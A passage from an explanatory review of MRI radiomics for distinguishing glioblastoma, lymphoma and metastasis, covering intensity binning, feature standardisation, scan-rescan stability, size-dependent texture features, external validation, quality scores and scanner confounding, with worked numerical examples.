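Both non-zero proportions are 0.5 and their levels differ by 1, so the contrast is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

If the scanner adds 3 to every voxel, the row becomes 27, 29, 27, 29, and all four values fall into the same bin. Both voxels in every pair now have the same level, so the contrast is 0, as it would be for a uniform row, even though neighbouring voxels still differ by 2.

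A real tumour has thousands of voxels, usually spread over many bins. A small shift moves only the voxels near a bin edge to a new level, so the contrast usually changes much less than in this example.

The alternative is to fix the number of bins and spread them over the range of values in the tumour. With two bins, the boundary falls at 25 for the original row and 28 for the shifted row, and both have a contrast of 1. But a row of 0, 200, 0, 200 would also have a contrast of 1, although its voxels differ a hundred times as much. With a bin width of 25, its contrast would be 64. Fixing the number of bins therefore keeps contrast the same when brightness shifts, but discards the size of the differences between voxels.

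A bin width of 25 is far too wide for a z-scored image, in which most values lie between −3 and 3. PyRadiomics places the bin edges at multiples of the width, so the only edge in that range is at zero. Texture features would then depend only on which voxels were brighter than the image's average. Mitchell-Hay and colleagues avoided this by normalising brightness to a scale of 100 and using bins 5 units wide.

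Run-length and size-zone texture features also depend on the bins. A run-length matrix counts unbroken lines of voxels at the same level, and a size-zone matrix counts connected patches. The original row has four runs of one voxel each, while the shifted row has a single run of four.

### What the standardisation initiative fixed

*Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* notes that even a simple feature such as sphericity can vary with the formula a program uses. To address this, the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international collaboration, agreed on definitions and published reference values for 169 features. According to Mitchell-Hay and colleagues, the values came from CT, PET and T1-weighted MRI scans of 51 patients. Developers can run their software on reference data and check whether the results match the agreed values.

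Shiri, Hajianfar and colleagues (2020) note in *Repeatability of radiomic features in magnetic resonance imaging of glioblastoma* that PyRadiomics follows the IBSI definitions except for kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0 under the IBSI definition and 3 in PyRadiomics. A model trained on values from one program could therefore make errors when given values from another, even if both programs analysed the same image.

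Zhang and colleagues report that the initiative also recommends using a fixed number of bins when preparing MRI images, whereas PyRadiomics uses a fixed bin width by default. The initiative recommends resampling images to cubic voxels, but warns that resampling adds artificial information if the new voxels are smaller and loses real information if they are larger.

Standardising the formulas does not remove differences between scans. Two programs that follow the IBSI definitions would both calculate a contrast of 1 for the original row and 0 for the shifted row, so the same tissue would still get different values after the scanner's brightness had changed.

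### Rescans of phantoms and brains

Yu and colleagues tested T1, T2 and FLAIR brain protocols on their phantom. They scanned it twice in one session, once a day for 30 days, and once on the second machine. A feature counted as stable if its ICC was above 0.9 and its coefficient of variation below 10%. For each test, the table gives the share of 92 first-order and texture features that were stable with that test's best preprocessing.

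| Sequence | Twice in one session | Daily for 30 days | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 86% | 42% | 66% |
| T2 | 89% | 63% | 50% |
| FLAIR | 90% | 46% | 76% |

A team that tested features on only two scans from one session would therefore keep many that fail when the scans are a month apart or come from another machine of the same model. The percentages are also biased upward, because Yu and colleagues tried more than 250 combinations of voxel size, binning and normalisation and chose the best one for each test.

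The best setting for FLAIR over 30 days combined z-scoring with bins 100 units wide. Unless the software also multiplied the z-scores by a large factor, nearly all voxels would fall into one or two grey levels. The features would then be stable mainly because there was little texture left to measure.

Mitchell-Hay and colleagues scanned 14 healthy volunteers instead of a phantom. The volunteers visited three centres twice within two weeks, and all three used 1.5-tesla scanners from the same manufacturer. The region of interest was the whole brain on T1-weighted images. Between centres, 83% of the 1,595 features had an ICC below 0.5, and only 40 features had one above 0.9.

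Healthy brains resemble one another, so the same features might have a higher ICC in patients with varied tumours. The scan settings also differed slightly between centres, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scanners.

Only eight features were repeatable at all three centres when volunteers were rescanned on the same scanner, and none of them was among the 40 that agreed well between centres. A feature's repeatability on one scanner was therefore a poor predictor of its reproducibility on another.

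Shiri and colleagues analysed contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR images of 17 patients with glioblastoma, scanned on two consecutive days on the same machine. They outlined each tumour on the first scan and used software to align the second scan with the first. The average share of features with an ICC above 0.95 ranged from 19% to 32%, depending on the alignment method. An aligned outline can cover slightly different tissue on the second day, so a feature may change even if the tumour and the image brightness stay the same.

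### Phantoms from four vendors and scans of other organs

Four institutions scanned the same 3D-printed objects for *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors* (Duong, Lee and colleagues, 2026). This phantom held three plastic grids in water and two egg-shaped shells filled with vitamin capsules and olive oil. The team scanned it ten times on each machine, including 1.5-tesla scanners from GE, Siemens and Philips and low-field scanners from ViewRay, and computed 107 features per object.

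Features of the grids varied less than features of the eggs, and T1 images gave slightly steadier values than T2 images. So a feature's stability depends on the object even on one scanner, and a feature that is steady in a regular grid may not be in an irregular tumour. The GE scanner gave the most consistent values, but the vendors' settings differed, so this is weak evidence that GE scanners are better.

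In *Radiomics feature robustness as measured using an MRI phantom*, the average ICC on one scanner was 0.96 for a phantom but 0.85 for a volunteer.

Features can change even when the patient stays on the same scanner. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in Four Abdominal Organs*, imaged the liver, spleen and both kidneys of 37 volunteers with normal or accelerated T2-weighted scans. They turned the raw signals into images with either standard software or a neural network. The mean intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measured agreement with features from normal scans and standard software, was 0.52 to 0.61 with manually corrected organ outlines and 0.61 to 0.68 with fully automatic ones.

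The volunteers held their breath separately for each scan, and the study did not repeat any scan with identical settings, so some of the disagreement may come from movement and ordinary scan noise. Movement should matter less in the brain, but hospitals also use accelerated scans and neural-network reconstruction for brain imaging. A software upgrade could change a classifier's features without visibly changing image quality.

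Zhang and colleagues' prostate study did include a simple repeat scan. Each of 43 men left the 3-tesla scanner for a minute or two and then had a second scan. Two readers outlined 87 lesions in total, and one of them outlined the lesions on the first scans again more than six months later. A feature counted as stable only if its concordance correlation coefficient was at least 0.75 in every comparison.

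On the ADC maps, only seven of 107 features passed. Five were first-order features, including the mean and median, and two were texture features. On T2 images, 52 features passed after the software had corrected uneven brightness and divided the signal by that of a muscle. The test was harder for ADC because its features also had to agree between two types of diffusion scan, so the higher T2 count is not good evidence that T2 brightness is a more reliable measurement than ADC.

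### Is shape stable and texture unstable?

Researchers often expect shape features to be stable and texture features to be unstable, and some brain data support this. *Radiomics Repeatability Pitfalls in a Scan-Rescan MRI Study of Glioblastoma* (Hoebel, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports that size and shape features were on average more repeatable than brightness and texture features in 48 patients with glioblastoma who each had two scans.

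But the result depends on who or what draws the second outline. All the shape features in Shiri and colleagues' study had an ICC above 0.95 because the software copied the outline from the first scan to the second. Yu and colleagues also copied their outlines, so they left shape out of the analysis. A near-perfect ICC for shape in such a study does not show whether two readers would outline the same tumour in the same way.

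Shape features can be the least stable type when readers draw separate outlines. Al-Mubarak and Alshuhri (2025), in *Using Delta MRI-Based Radiomics for Monitoring Early Peri-Tumoral Changes*, implanted human glioblastoma cells in nine mice and outlined the tissue around the tumours on several kinds of MRI. Of 14 shape features, only one diameter reached an ICC of 0.8 between the two readers, and only on T1 images. First-order features agreed best, particularly on ADC maps and other quantitative images.

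The boundary of that tissue is hard to see, and moving it slightly can change a shape feature a lot while barely changing the average ADC inside it. All the mice also received the same cells and were scanned at the same times, so similar tumour sizes and shapes may have lowered the ICC. Nine animals are too few to estimate an ICC precisely, and the study didn't test scan noise.

The prostate study found the same weakness in patients. Shape features were mostly unstable on the ADC maps, where lesion edges are hard to see, but were more stable on T2 images. Outlines drawn by two readers overlapped by only about 53% on average, and outlines repeated by one reader overlapped by about 63%.

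Texture features aren't always the least stable family. In Mitchell-Hay and colleagues' study, eight features were repeatable at all three centres. Seven of them were co-occurrence texture features from filtered images, and none was a shape feature.

Shape features are calculated from the tumour outline, so they are as stable as the outline. The volume of a sharply bounded meningioma may be easier to reproduce than the shape of the swelling around a glioblastoma. Texture features depend on the outline, the scan and the binning of intensities, so more things can change them.

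### Texture features that measure tumour volume

Some texture features increase with the size of the region even when the pattern inside stays the same. Grey-level non-uniformity, computed from the run-length matrix, is an example. The software counts the runs at each grey level, squares each count, adds up the squares and divides by the total number of runs.

The row 1, 2, 1, 2 has two runs at each level, so its grey-level non-uniformity is (2² + 2²) / 4 = 2. A row twice as long with the same alternating pattern has four runs at each level, which gives (4² + 4²) / 8 = 4. The feature doubles, although the texture is identical and the contrast is still 1. Dividing by the number of runs again gives 0.5 for both rows, and PyRadiomics offers this normalised version as a separate feature.

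Size probably explains many of the most stable features in the brain studies. All 40 of Mitchell-Hay and colleagues' highly reproducible features belong to groups that depend on size:

- Four measure the volume or diameter of the brain.
- Twenty-four measure energy, the sum of squared brightness over all voxels.
- Seven measure run-length non-uniformity, which grows with the region.
- Five measure coarseness, which shrinks as the region grows.

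Brain volume had an ICC of 0.93, as did most of the energy features. The energy features may have been stable because the volunteers' brains stayed the same size, not because the scanners recorded brightness consistently.

In Shiri and colleagues' glioblastoma study, the features that passed most often included the same kinds of non-uniformity, coarseness and energy. Copying the outline kept the region's size almost constant, which would have made these features look repeatable. In the prostate study, both stable texture features on ADC maps were versions of grey-level non-uniformity.

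A size-dependent feature can mislead a doctor who reads its name literally. If glioblastomas are larger than lymphomas at the hospital that supplied the training data, a model could use grey-level non-uniformity to separate them, and an explanation might describe the glioblastomas as "heterogeneous" when they are only bigger. This size difference could disappear at a hospital that finds glioblastomas earlier. Developers can compare the feature with tumour volume and test whether it still separates tumours of similar size.

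Tumour size can also affect how stable a feature is, because a small tumour has fewer voxel pairs and a larger share of them lie at its edge. *Evaluation of FET PET Radiomics Feature Repeatability in Glioma Patients* reports that tumour volume affected repeatability, though it used PET scans, which measure uptake of a radioactive tracer, rather than MRI.

### How analysis choices change the result

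Software choices can alter features even when the scan and the tumour outline stay the same. In *Impact of image preprocessing methods on reproducibility of radiomic features*, researchers varied only how they corrected uneven brightness and filtered noise in glioblastoma scans. The share of features that remained highly robust ranged from 17% to 31% depending on the part of the tumour, and was highest in dead tissue.

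Changes in feature values don't necessarily change how well a model works. Namdar et al. built 288 versions of one public dataset of 369 gliomas, 293 high-grade and 76 low-grade. The versions covered every combination of four MRI sequences, four tumour regions, three bin widths and six ways of handling brightness, including leaving it unadjusted. For each version, they trained and tested models on 100 random splits of the patients, which gave 28,800 test results.

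Bin width made almost no difference, with average AUCs of 0.892, 0.891 and 0.890 for widths of 15, 25 and 35. One of the normalisation methods limited brightness to between 0 and 1. If the software applied these bin widths directly to those images, nearly all voxels would share one bin at any of the three widths, so changing the width would have little effect. The models could still use first-order and shape features, some of which don't need bins.

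The sequence and the region mattered more. The average AUC was 0.931 for contrast-enhanced T1 and 0.864 for FLAIR. Among regions, the dead and non-enhancing core gave the highest AUC, at 0.942. This region may be mostly dead tissue in many high-grade gliomas but living tumour in low-grade ones that don't enhance, in which case its outline would already contain part of the label.

The scores also depended on how the patients happened to be divided into training and test groups. In almost half of the 288 versions, at least one of the 100 divisions gave an AUC above 0.99, and some reached 1.00. Each test group contained only about 15 low-grade gliomas, so a favourable division could make a model look perfect. The best version averaged 0.956, but a team that divided its patients only once could have reported 1.00 in good faith. The test patients also came from the same dataset as the training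 patients, so even the averages don't show how well the models would work in a new hospital.

### Should researchers discard unstable features first?

Many guidelines advise researchers to remove unstable features before training a model. An early reproducibility study argued that features "must be reproducible to qualify as biomarkers for clinical care". Zhang and colleagues likewise call repeatability a basic requirement. If a feature's value changes when a patient is repositioned and scanned again, a model may learn noise, and a doctor can't treat the value as a property of the tumour.

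*Reproducibility of radiomic features using network analysis* warns that models built on unstable features can fail on new patients. One of its examples is a CT texture feature that was linked to survival in one group of lung cancer patients but not in another. Instability could explain that result, but a stable feature can also fail if the patients differ or the original link was a coincidence.

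Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, argues that reproducibility and predictive value are independent. In a thought experiment, each room of a house is a feature, and the task is to predict whether an elephant is in the house. If the elephant walks from the kitchen to the bedroom between two measurements, the features for both rooms change, but a model that uses the features from all the rooms still gives the correct answer.

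The same can happen with a tumour that a scanner images in slices. Suppose its area is 2, 6 and 4 cm² in three neighbouring slices. On a second scan, the patient's head lies at a slightly different angle and the areas are 4, 6 and 2 cm². Two of the three features have changed greatly, but the three areas still add up to 12 cm². Discarding the unstable slices would leave only the middle one, which isn't enough to work out the tumour's total size.

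Demircioğlu also tested the idea on two MRI and two CT datasets, none of them of brain tumours. The experiment compared a slice 3 mm above each tumour's largest cross-section with one 3 mm below it, in place of a second scan. A concordance threshold then divided 1,015 features into reproducible and non-reproducible ones. Models used either group alone or all the features.

The results varied by dataset:

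- For liver metastases on CT, the reproducible features gave the best model.
- For soft-tissue tumours on MRI (desmoid tumours and sarcomas), the non-reproducible features outperformed the reproducible ones, especially at a threshold of about 0.75.
- For gastrointestinal tumours on CT, the non-reproducible features also did better at thresholds up to about 0.92, but a model with all the features did as well as one with only the reproducible ones.
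- For fatty tumours on MRI, the non-reproducible features did worse, but removing them brought no improvement over using all the features.

Filtering can therefore remove useful information. But two slices 6 mm apart show different tissue, so a feature could differ between them because the tumour itself varies, even though it might be reproducible in a real rescan. The test patients came from the same datasets as the training patients, so the experiment didn't test filtering on an unfamiliar scanner, where unstable features should do the most harm. Demircioğlu acknowledges this and makes no general recommendation for or against filtering.

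In *Reproducible Radiomics Features from Multi-MRI-Scanner Test–Retest-Study*, Wennmann, Rotkopf and colleagues (2024) trained models to estimate the share of cancerous plasma cells in bone marrow from T1-weighted MRI. They used 117 scans from one hospital for training and 143 from seven others for testing. Earlier rescans of patients with the same group of diseases had shown which of 258 features were stable. On the same scanner with the same protocol, 75 features were stable, but only 31 of those were also stable when the protocol or scanner changed.

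Keeping only those 31 features raised one type of model's correlation with the biopsy results in the external hospitals from 0.18 to 0.43. For another type, a random forest, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.33, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The random forest with all the features had the best external result, so filtering did not always produce a better model.

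Filtering did much better in an experiment on fruit and vegetables. Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, trained models to recognise four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions from MRI scans, then tested them on types of MRI sequence not used in training. They scored the models by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

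In the hardest test, models using eight features that were stable across all five sequences kept an F1 above 0.86. Models using all 107 features fell to 0.29, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four equally common fruits. The paper's abstract puts this loss at 40% and its results show roughly 70%, but the stable features did better by either figure.

This is strong evidence that unstable features can ruin a model, but tumours are a harder test. Size alone might separate some of the fruits on any sequence, whereas lymphomas and glioblastomas overlap in size. The eight features also came from an earlier analysis of the same phantom on all five sequences, so the test sequences had already influenced which features were chosen. Moving a model from one type of sequence to another is also a larger change than moving it between two hospitals that both use contrast-enhanced T1.

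Any filter also depends on the retest data behind it. In a simulation, Demircioğlu found that concordance estimates varied widely in small samples and warned against relying on fewer than 50 cases. The glioblastoma study by Shiri and colleagues had 17 patients, and the study by Mitchell-Hay and colleagues had 14 volunteers. A feature close to the cut-off in either study could easily have fallen on the other side of it if the study had used different participants.

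### Why the answer differs for prediction and explanation

Researchers can find out whether prediction requires every feature to be stable by training models with and without the unstable features and comparing their accuracy at other hospitals. If the model that includes them is more accurate there, prediction doesn't require every feature to be stable.

An explanation that names a single feature has to meet a stricter standard. In the slice example, a program might correctly report a large tumour after both scans but give a different slice as the reason each time. The sum of the slice areas would be a better reason because it stays the same. An explanation can therefore use unstable features if it combines them into a stable quantity that a doctor can understand.

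An explanation that lists only the stable features is unfaithful if the model also relies on unstable ones. When doctors need reasons based on individual features, developers have a good case for removing unstable features before training, even if the model becomes slightly less accurate.

A stable feature can still be useless for explaining a classifier's decision. The feature that most often ranked first in Namdar et al.'s models measures patches of high values in an image that the software derives from local kurtosis. Even if this feature were perfectly repeatable, a radiologist couldn't tell from looking at the scan whether its value was high.

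## Whether tumour types still separate in other hospitals

Researchers rarely test whether a single feature still separates the tumour types at a new hospital. They usually test whether the whole classifier still gives the right answers, which is easier but doesn't show whether each feature still supports the answers it is used to explain.

### Pooled results for glioblastoma, metastasis and lymphoma

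A 2026 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* combined 39 radiomics studies with 11,558 patients. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, reports its pooled results:

| Task and test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, internal test | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, external test | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| Three-way task, recognising glioblastoma | 84.4% | 82.5% |
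| Three-way task, recognising lymphoma | 75.0% | 94.4% |
| Three-way task, recognising metastasis | 70.6% | not given |

In the three-way task, models recognised 70.6% of metastases, which is a reason for caution about three-way classifiers. Comparing this figure with the two-way results doesn't show how much harder metastases become to recognise once lymphoma is a possible answer. Guessing would be right half the time with two choices but only a third of the time with three, different studies contributed to the two tasks, and Yesil doesn't say which tumour the two-way sensitivity refers to.

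Despite the high specificity for lymphoma, only about 60% of the "lymphoma" labels would be right if one mass in ten were a lymphoma.

Sensitivity in the two-way task was 5.1 percentage points lower in external tests than in internal ones. Yesil attributes the gap to differences in scanners and imaging protocols. Those differences may explain part of it, but Yesil doesn't report whether the same models produced both figures, and the gap means little without that information.

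Suppose ten teams each build a model. Six of the models have an internal sensitivity of 93% and are never tested elsewhere. The other four have a sensitivity of 83% both in their own hospital and in another. The internal average is 89% and the external average is 83%, although none of the models tested elsewhere did worse there. The gap between the averages can also understate the loss. If the four models tested elsewhere fell from 95% to 84%, and the other six had an internal sensitivity of 85%, the averages would be 89% and 84%. The gap would be 5 points, although each model tested elsewhere lost 11.

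For this reason, *Radiomics-Based Outcome Prediction in Transarterial Radioembolization (TARE) of Hepatic Malignancies*, a review of liver cancer studies, lists internal and external AUCs separately and does not pool them. Researchers can measure a drop in performance only if they test the same finished model on both internal and external data. Liang and colleagues did this with their image-only model, which scored lower in the second hospital. In *Machine learning applications for the differentiation of primary central nervous system lymphoma*, Nguyen, Blears and colleagues (2018) also noted poorer performance on an external data set.

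### Differences between studies, missing results and patient selection

A pooled average can be precise even when the studies behind it disagree (heterogeneity). Brak and colleagues pooled 15 studies of tumour outlining that scored the overlap between a program's outline and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.871, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.852 to 0.889. A hospital considering a program needs the wider prediction interval, 0.788 to 0.953, which covers the likely result of a new study.

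Yesil gives neither interval for the classification results. Earlier meta-analyses suggest that a prediction interval would be wide. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Brain Gliomas* describes a 2022 meta-analysis of ten studies of glioblastoma and lymphoma, with 1,311 patients. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 99% and specificity from 87% to 100%. Another 2022 meta-analysis, of 23 studies of glioma and lymphoma, also found high heterogeneity.

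Publication bias could make all these averages too high, because small studies with poor results may go unpublished. The higher sensitivity that Du and colleagues found in small ADC studies fits this pattern. *Radiomics-based prediction of pituitary adenoma consistency* also found signs of a small-study effect, although those models predicted tumour firmness, not type.

In Brak and colleagues' outlining studies, by contrast, the less precise studies tended to report lower scores, so the imbalance is poor evidence that small studies with bad results are missing. A score near 1 also has little room to vary, which makes high-scoring studies look precise regardless of their size.

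How researchers choose patients can matter as much as where they test. QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging bias in diagnostic studies, covers patient selection. *MRI-based radiomics for noninvasive prediction of GPC3 expression in hepatocellular carcinoma*, a liver cancer review, uses a version that checks whether researchers enrolled patients consecutively or at random, and whether they avoided a "two-gate" design, which recruits the cases and the comparison group separately.

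A two-gate study of brain tumours would take confirmed lymphomas from one list and confirmed glioblastomas from another. It would leave out patients whose biopsy was inconclusive or whose mass turned out to be inflammation, although doctors also see these patients before the diagnosis is known. A second hospital that selects its patients in the same way will reproduce a good result without showing how well the classifier would work in an ordinary clinic.

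### Two multi-centre studies of glioblastoma and lymphoma

*Radiomics-based differentiation between glioblastoma and primary central nervous system lymphoma* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared MRI with CT in 401 glioblastomas and 142 lymphomas from three Chinese hospitals. The first hospital supplied 238 patients for training and 101 for an internal test. The external test used 204 patients from the other two hospitals, one with Philips scanners and the other with GE scanners. The team computed 1,084 features from each type of image, separately for the enhancing and non-enhancing parts of the tumour.

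*Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model and biological correlates in brain glioblastoma-lymphoma differentiation* used only contrast-enhanced T1 images, but from 11 scanners made by five manufacturers. Four hospitals supplied 868 patients for training and internal testing, and a fifth hospital supplied 241 for the external test. The team trained three algorithms on 1,015 radiomic features, on the tumour's position among 189 mapped brain regions, and on both together.

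| Study | What the model used | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Yuan and colleagues | Contrast-enhanced T1 | 0.963 | 0.907 |
| Yu, Yuan and colleagues | ADC | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Yu, Yuan and colleagues | CT without contrast | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| Yu, Yuan and colleagues | T2 | 0.952 | 0.819 |
| Yu, Yuan and colleagues | FLAIR | 0.934 | 0.781 |
| *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model* | Radiomic features | 0.887–0.928 | 0.872–0.897 |
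| *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model* | Position in the brain | 0.774–0.801 | 0.763–0.774 |
| *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model* | Both | 0.956–0.967 | 0.966–0.980 |

The results from Yu, Yuan and colleagues are for the enhancing part of the tumour. The table omits their model for T1 images without contrast because the paper reports inconsistent results for it, listing an external AUC of 0.946 but also describing a fall of 19.7%.

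The tumour types clearly still separated in the new hospitals. Contrast-enhanced T1 was the best single type of image in the CT comparison. Adding the tumour's position made the other team's model more accurate and less sensitive to the change of hospital. Lymphomas were relatively more common in the brainstem and cerebellum, and glioblastomas in the insula and the inner temporal lobe. A scanner's brightness settings don't change where a tumour is, but which patients are referred to a hospital might affect the tumour positions it sees.

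A classifier can make many more errors even when its AUC falls only modestly. In the CT comparison, the AUC of the contrast-enhanced T1 model fell by 0.056 in the external hospitals. The model correctly labelled 77% of glioblastomas there, down from 95%, and 92% of lymphomas, up from 88%. If the team used the same cut-off throughout, the external patients' scores had shifted towards lymphoma.

One of the radiomics-only models in the five-centre study made the opposite error, misclassifying lymphomas as glioblastoma. Its AUC also fell by 0.056, from 0.928 to 0.872. At a cut-off of 0.50, it correctly classified 66% of lymphomas in the internal test but only 41% in the external one. Adding the tumour's position to the model raised the external figure to 85%.

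The five-centre team's external test was the stricter of the two, because it left the fifth hospital's radiomic features uncorrected, as they would be when a hospital first used the program. Yu, Yuan and colleagues statistically corrected for site differences across the patients of all three hospitals together, using each patient's diagnosis. A new hospital could not do this, because it would not yet know the diagnoses. For the model that combined both parts of the tumour on contrast-enhanced T1, the external AUC was 0.917 with the correction and 0.875 without it, and the lower figure is the better estimate of how the model would perform at a new hospital.

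### Did the same features matter in each hospital?

Neither team reported this. Yu, Yuan and colleagues split their external results by scanner manufacturer and found AUCs for contrast-enhanced T1 of 0.896 in the Philips hospital and 0.889 in the GE hospital. The total score therefore ranked patients about equally well in both hospitals, but these AUCs don't show whether any single feature did.

The feature SHAP ranked first, by a wide margin, was a texture measure of how well a voxel's grey level predicts its neighbour's. The paper links it to blood vessel growth and cell density, but doesn't report its AUC or its direction in each hospital.

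For another feature, the 10th percentile of ADC, the direction of the effect is unclear even in the pooled data. The figure caption says that positive SHAP values favour glioblastoma, but the discussion says that a low ADC supports lymphoma through positive values, and they can't both be right. Before testing "low ADC" as a reason in a second hospital, researchers would have to establish which tumour type the model had learned to associate with it.

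Yu, Yuan and colleagues also cite high ICCs as evidence that CT features are stable across hospitals. Those ICCs came from two radiologists who each outlined the same 30 patients' scans twice, so they measure only how stable the features are when the outlining is repeated.

The five-centre study came closer to checking what its classifier relied on. The position features alone had an external AUC of 0.763 to 0.774, only slightly below the internal result, so position as a whole was still predictive in the fifth hospital. The regions that contributed could still have changed. The team calculated SHAP values for only one of its three combined models and did not compare them between hospitals.

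Its AUCs for individual hospitals, which ranged from 0.944 to 1.000 for that model, don't provide the missing evidence. One hospital contributed only 10 lymphomas in total. If the team split each hospital's patients in the same proportions, about three of those lymphomas were in the internal test group, and with so few, a perfect score would not be surprising.

Some of the texture features may also have been proxies for tumour size. The median volume was 44 ml for glioblastoma and 17 ml for lymphoma, and the features SHAP ranked as important included some from the size-zone matrix, where some features increase with the size of the region. If the size difference were smaller in another hospital, such a feature could become much less useful while the position features kept the AUC high.

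### How often researchers test elsewhere

External validation is uncommon. Of the 213 studies that Brak and colleagues reviewed, 40 (18.8%) included it, 166 tested only on data from the same source, and 7 did not report how they tested. About 120 of the 213 involved classification, detection or grading, and the rest dealt with other tasks such as outlining.

Even the 18.8% overstates independent testing, because most of those 40 studies trained on one public collection and tested on another, and public collections can share patients. Successive releases of BraTS, a widely used set of glioma scans, contain many of the same cases, so a model trained on one release and tested on a later one may have some of its training cases in its test set.

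Two of the reviewers' examples show how different "external" results can be. MobDenseNet reached an AUC of 0.999 across two public collections. DISCERN, which uses blood-flow scans from several hospitals to separate glioblastoma, metastasis and lymphoma, reached 0.83 in a study of 568 patients. The tasks and images also differ, so the kind of test doesn't explain the whole gap, but DISCERN's result is much more relevant to a hospital that has to distinguish those three tumours.

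An external test can also be too small to be very informative. *Radiomics-guided multimodal MRI fusion framework for non-enhanced glioblastoma noninvasive identification* reports an AUC of 0.969 in 12 external patients, higher than the 0.935 in its internal test. Four of the external patients had one tumour type and eight had the other, so the AUC is based on ranking 32 pairs. One pair in the wrong order gives 0.969, and a second would lower the AUC to 0.938.

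Only 40 studies in Brak and colleagues' review used an explanation method such as SHAP or a heat map. The same number ran external tests, but these were not necessarily the same studies. Of eight studies that the reviewers examined closely, three did both, and DISCERN was the only classifier among the three.

The reviewers could not extract a robustness figure from any of the 213 studies. Such a figure would measure how much performance a classifier loses when the scans are noisier, lower in resolution or from a different source. The reviewers acknowledge that their extraction form may have missed informal checks. Still, a hospital could not learn from this literature how much performance a typical classifier loses when the images get slightly worse.

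### What quality scores measure

The Radiomics Quality Score (RQS) rates how carefully a team carried out and reported a study. It has 16 items and a maximum of 36 points. Registering a prospective study earns 7 points. Validating the model in several other hospitals earns up to 5, and doing no validation loses 5. Other items cover calibration, comparison with current practice, and sharing data and code.

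Forty-two published studies that distinguished glioma from lymphoma, metastasis or other brain diseases scored poorly, with a median of just under 9 of the 36 points. Agosti and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of gene changes in gliomas and found that they varied widely in quality and used the standard feature definitions inconsistently.

A high RQS gives little reason to trust a study's explanations, although a low one is a reason to doubt its accuracy figures. Only three of the 36 points are for direct tests of feature stability: one for repeated outlines, one for phantom scans and one for scanning patients more than once. A team could skip all three tests and still score 33. It could also score 36 without checking whether a feature points towards the same tumour type in each hospital.

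Newer tools place more emphasis on the features themselves. *Multiparametric MRI-based radiomics model integrating tumor lesion and periprostatic adipose tissue*, a prostate cancer study, lists reproducibility as a separate assessment area in version 2.0 of the score.

### Why external validation does not validate the reasons

A classifier adds up evidence from several features, so one can fail while another makes up for it. Suppose a classifier scores each tumour on how low its ADC is and how evenly it enhances, then adds the two scores. A higher total favours lymphoma.

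In both hospitals, glioblastomas average 0 on each score. Within each tumour type, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently. Only the lymphoma averages differ between the hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma average, low-ADC score | 1 | 0 |
| Lymphoma average, even-enhancement score | 1 | 2 |
| AUC of low ADC alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| AUC of even enhancement alone | 0.76 | 0.92 |
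| AUC of the total | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Low ADC is useful in hospital A and worthless in hospital B, but the program's AUC, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both at every cut-off, because the totals have the same average and spread. If the two tumours are equally common, the probabilities it reports will also be right on average. A team that looked only at the program's output could not detect the change, no matter how many patients it tested.

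The change can make the program's probabilities wrong for individual patients. A mass with a low-ADC score of 2 and an even-enhancement score of 0 has a total of 2, which the program converts to a 73% probability of lymphoma, with low ADC as the reason. That probability is correct in hospital A, but in hospital B the true figure is only 12%, because ADC carries no information there and the enhancement is typical of glioblastoma. A mass with the two scores reversed would also have a total of 2, but its true probability in hospital B would be 88%. The program's overestimates for patients like the first cancel out its underestimates for patients like the second.

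The explanation is faithful in both hospitals, since the program adds the low-ADC score to the total in the same way. But low ADC is no longer evidence of lymphoma in hospital B, and it could even be evidence against lymphoma there. If the lymphoma averages in hospital B were −0.5 for low ADC and 2.5 for even enhancement, the total would still have an AUC of 0.84, but low ADC alone would have an AUC of 0.36.

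The program's AUC can also fall while some of its reasons remain valid. If the averages were 1 for low ADC and 0 for even enhancement, the AUC of the total would drop to 0.69, but low ADC would still separate the tumours as well as it did in hospital A.

Real classifiers use many more than two features, and radiomic features are often closely correlated, so they can compensate for one another in more ways. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* gives this correlation as the reason predictive features often don't correspond to biomarkers.

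To validate a reason the program gives, researchers can report the AUC of each named feature in each hospital, always with the same tumour type as positive. They can also check the program's accuracy in the patients for whom it gave that reason. In hospital B, this check would reveal the problem, because most patients labelled "lymphoma" mainly for their low ADC would have glioblastoma.

Data for such checks often already exist. Each of the external hospitals in the CT and MRI comparison had about 100 patients. With 27 lymphomas and 75 glioblastomas, a feature with an AUC of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.87. This estimate is precise enough to tell a useful feature from a worthless one, but not to detect a small loss of separation.

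## Features that reflect the scanner, the hospital or the patient

A feature can separate lymphoma from glioblastoma in a data set without measuring anything about either tumour. This happens when a confounder, such as the scanner, changes the feature and also differs between the two groups of patients. Repeat scans may not reveal the confounding, because a confounded feature can give the same value every time.

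### Confounding and noise

Suppose hospital A supplies 80 lymphomas and 20 glioblastomas, and hospital B supplies 20 lymphomas and 80 glioblastomas. One feature measures the faint brightness of the empty air around the head, which is always higher on hospital A's scanner. A model trained on all 200 patients learns to label scans with a bright background as lymphoma and the rest as glioblastoma. It correctly labels the 80 lymphomas from hospital A and the 80 glioblastomas from hospital B, so its accuracy is 80%. The feature's AUC is also 0.80.

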